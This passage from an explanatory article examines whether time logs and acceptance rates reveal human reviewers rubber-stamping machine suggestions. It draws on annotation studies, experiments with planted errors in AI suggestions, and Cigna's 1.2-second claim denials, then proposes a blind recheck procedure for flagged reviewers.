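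The students' accuracy doesn't answer the question either. It was 91% with the fixed model and 83% with the retrained one, compared with 71% without suggestions. But the researchers measured accuracy on 60 control tweets from the same 200 that the model had learned from. The suggestions on those tweets were 97% correct in one group and 94% correct in the other, so only about two were wrong in the first group and four in the second. The students benefited from correct suggestions, but there were too few wrong ones to show how well they handled those.

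### Too fast to have read

The researchers found one student who was almost certainly rubber-stamping, spending less than a second per tweet on average and accepting nearly every suggestion. All the others took at least seven seconds. The tweets averaged about 185 characters, or roughly 30 words, which take about seven seconds to read at 250 words a minute and more than three at twice that speed. The researchers removed the student's labels.

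A minimum time has to depend on the item. Sample code in Potato's manual flags annotators who spend less than two seconds on more than half of their items. That rule would flag the annotators who checked boxes in images in 1.6 seconds, even though they were working properly, and would miss someone who approved 500-word reports after five seconds. The code also flags annotators who leave more than 80% of items unchanged, which could include a perfect reviewer if 90% of the prefilled labels are right.

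Comparing each annotator's speed with suggestions to their own unassisted speed works better. Suppose an annotator takes 12 seconds to label a comment from scratch, including 3 seconds to pick the label. If the same person usually accepts suggestions after 8 seconds, they have had time to read the comment, but 2 seconds is probably too short.

The unassisted times should come from the same weeks as the assisted ones, because people speed up. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. The gaps were nearly the same for tweets the annotators agreed on and tweets they disputed, so short gaps didn't identify the difficult tweets. Each of the three annotators also repeated the same label in longer runs over time. If the items come in random order, longer runs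 may mean that people are answering out of habit.

A fast click after the suggestion appears is weaker evidence of anchoring than a short total time, because the person may have made up their mind before seeing the suggestion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants answered, saw an AI suggestion and then answered again. Their second answer took about half as long when the AI had agreed with their first. In Kovach and colleagues' face experiment, people who were very confident and then saw the AI agree took a median of two seconds to keep their answer.

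Some annotators also work fast. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes seven annotators who compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept the fastest annotator's ratings because this person was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. An earlier version of the paper adds that dropping these ratings changed the results about as much as dropping those of much slower annotators.

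None of this proves that the fast annotator read closely. Reading 1,000 words in 108 seconds requires a pace of more than 550 words a minute, even if rating the stories on six scales took no time. Someone who skims every story would also keep a steady pace. Having the annotator rate a few pairs again would have been a better test, since a careless reader's ratings should change more.

### Whether logs predict missed errors

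Researchers can plant errors in suggestions to test whether logs predict how often people miss them. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) added misleading lines to the suggestions that a code-completion tool gave 55 programming students in class. A student writing a counter might see a line that counted down instead of up. Students who accepted suggestions with the Tab key more often also accepted more of the misleading ones (correlation 0.73). The average time students took to react to a suggestion was only weakly correlated with accepting misleading ones (−0.26), and in a group this small that could be due to chance.

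The strong correlation is consistent with the example of reviewers A and B. The students differed widely in how many suggestions they accepted, and someone who accepts nearly every suggestion will also accept most of the planted errors. In a team whose members all accept 80 to 90%, the acceptance rate would be much less useful for ranking them. Projects should also record the final label rather than the first click, because the students edited an average of 17.7 suggestions immediately after accepting them, almost as many as they accepted unchanged.

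Errors in professional work are often harder to spot. In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with some Python experience supervised an AI coding agent. Some of its programs contained planted defects that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

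That looks like a useful warning sign, but participants who find a defect then have to fix it, so some of the extra five minutes may be a result of catching it. Kovach and colleagues similarly warn against interpreting their response times causally, because moving the slider takes time.

Activity was a poor sign of checking. When participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, probably because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference, and neither eye tracking nor heart rate gave a reliable signal. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory test, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds, so rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the defect, though a log would still record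 the extra run as effort.

Participants reported checking more thoroughly when they spent longer than they usually did, but people who were slower than others overall did not generally report being more thorough. Dissanayake and colleagues suspect that universal thresholds are unsuitable because people differ so much, which is another reason to compare annotators with themselves.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for more complex patterns. Its 77 participants ranked survival items, summarized an article and planned a trip, all with help from a chatbot that gave planted misinformation. The researchers logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and idle time, split the logs into clips of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar clips.

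In the trip-planning task, people who relied too much on the chatbot often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterward. But some people who followed the chatbot's errors had first paused for a long time and questioned its answer, and one reported that it had persuaded them. A rule that treats pauses as a sign of care would have missed these people's overreliance.

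The study gave each clip its participant's overall score for the task, so it can't show that a pattern came just before a particular missed error. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model, and that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same patterns.

Time is an even weaker guide to single decisions. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), technologists scoring short segments of sleep recordings spent only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds longer on segments with wrong recommendations. Faster work was associated with more errors among Levy and colleagues' clinicians. But in the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy, and workers averaged 55 seconds whether their answer was right or wrong. Slower workers accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones, which may explain why they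 were no more accurate overall.

People can spend longer on a decision and still rely more on the machine. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants deliberated longer when more depended on their decisions, but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Time logs were much more revealing at the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the treatment wasn't on an approved list for the diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

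One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending a minute on each patient's file would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

Nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and former employees, including the doctor who had led the system's development, told the reporters that company doctors didn't review the patient files. Together, the logs and testimony are strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Maryland's insurance regulator said that if medical directors were doing this, they would have difficulty meeting the state's requirements.

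Cigna told the reporters it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said the software used no AI and only matched billing codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It added that patients had already received the treatment and that these denials made up less than 1% of all claims. Those points help in judging how much harm the system did, but they don't show that doctors checked the denials.

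The logs also don't show how many denials were wrong. Someone who approves every recommendation the software makes has an undercorrection of 100% and an overcorrection of zero, so their error rate is the same as the software's. An outside reviewer found that the blood test in the article's main example had been medically necessary. But that patient was a doctor and had appealed repeatedly, so we can't infer from his case how common such errors were.

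Managers can encourage rubber-stamping when they use logs to demand speed. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many of these claims they had handled. A follow-up article, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards that set a four-minute target for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. Annotation projects can create similar pressure. HumanSignal suggests using Label Studio's dashboard to find the fastest annotators for urgent work and to help calculate contractors' pay.

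### From a flag to a blind recheck

Most of the reviewers a log flags may be working properly. In a hypothetical team of 200, 10 reviewers are rubber-stamping, and the log flags 8 of them along with 19 of the other 190. A manager who docked the pay of all 27 would punish 19 people who were working properly.

Monitoring is still worthwhile. ADGM's *Data Subject Rights*, guidance from an Abu Dhabi financial center, advises organizations to track how often human reviewers accept or reject AI output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, asking reviewers for a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and managing workloads so that they have time to think.

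For an annotation project, a fair procedure could work like this:

1. Look for innocent explanations, such as duplicate items, keyboard shortcuts or a clock that stops when the annotator opens the guidelines in another tab.
2. Draw a random sample of suggestions that the flagged reviewer accepted, and a similar sample from reviewers without a flag.
3. Give both samples to someone who sees neither the suggestions nor the earlier labels, and doesn't know which reviewer has the flag. Where the new label differs from the old one, a third person chooses between them without knowing where either came from.
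4. If the flagged reviewer's error rate is similar to the others', drop the flag and adjust the threshold for that person. If it is clearly higher, relabel the affected items and ask the reviewer what happened.

The reviewer should keep their pay during the recheck and be able to see and dispute the result. A high error rate may come from unclear guidelines, an impossible quota or an interface that makes corrections tedious, and replacing the reviewer would fix none of these. If the recheck shows repeated carelessness after the project has fixed these problems, the manager has much better grounds for acting than a time log would provide.

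Confirming blatant rubber-stamping doesn't take many rechecks. If the machine is right 80% of the time and a reviewer approves everything, a random sample of 50 accepted suggestions would contain about 10 errors, compared with two or three in a sample from reviewer B. Telling reviewer A from B would take about 300 items each because their error rates are closer, at about 10% of accepted suggestions for A and 5% for B. At 10 seconds per item, that is 50 minutes of labeling for each reviewer.

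Including unflagged reviewers gives a fair comparison and also finds errors that no speed rule would catch. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were highly confident in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, and most had done extra checks. An annotator who reads every item but still gives the machine's label too much weight may never be flagged.
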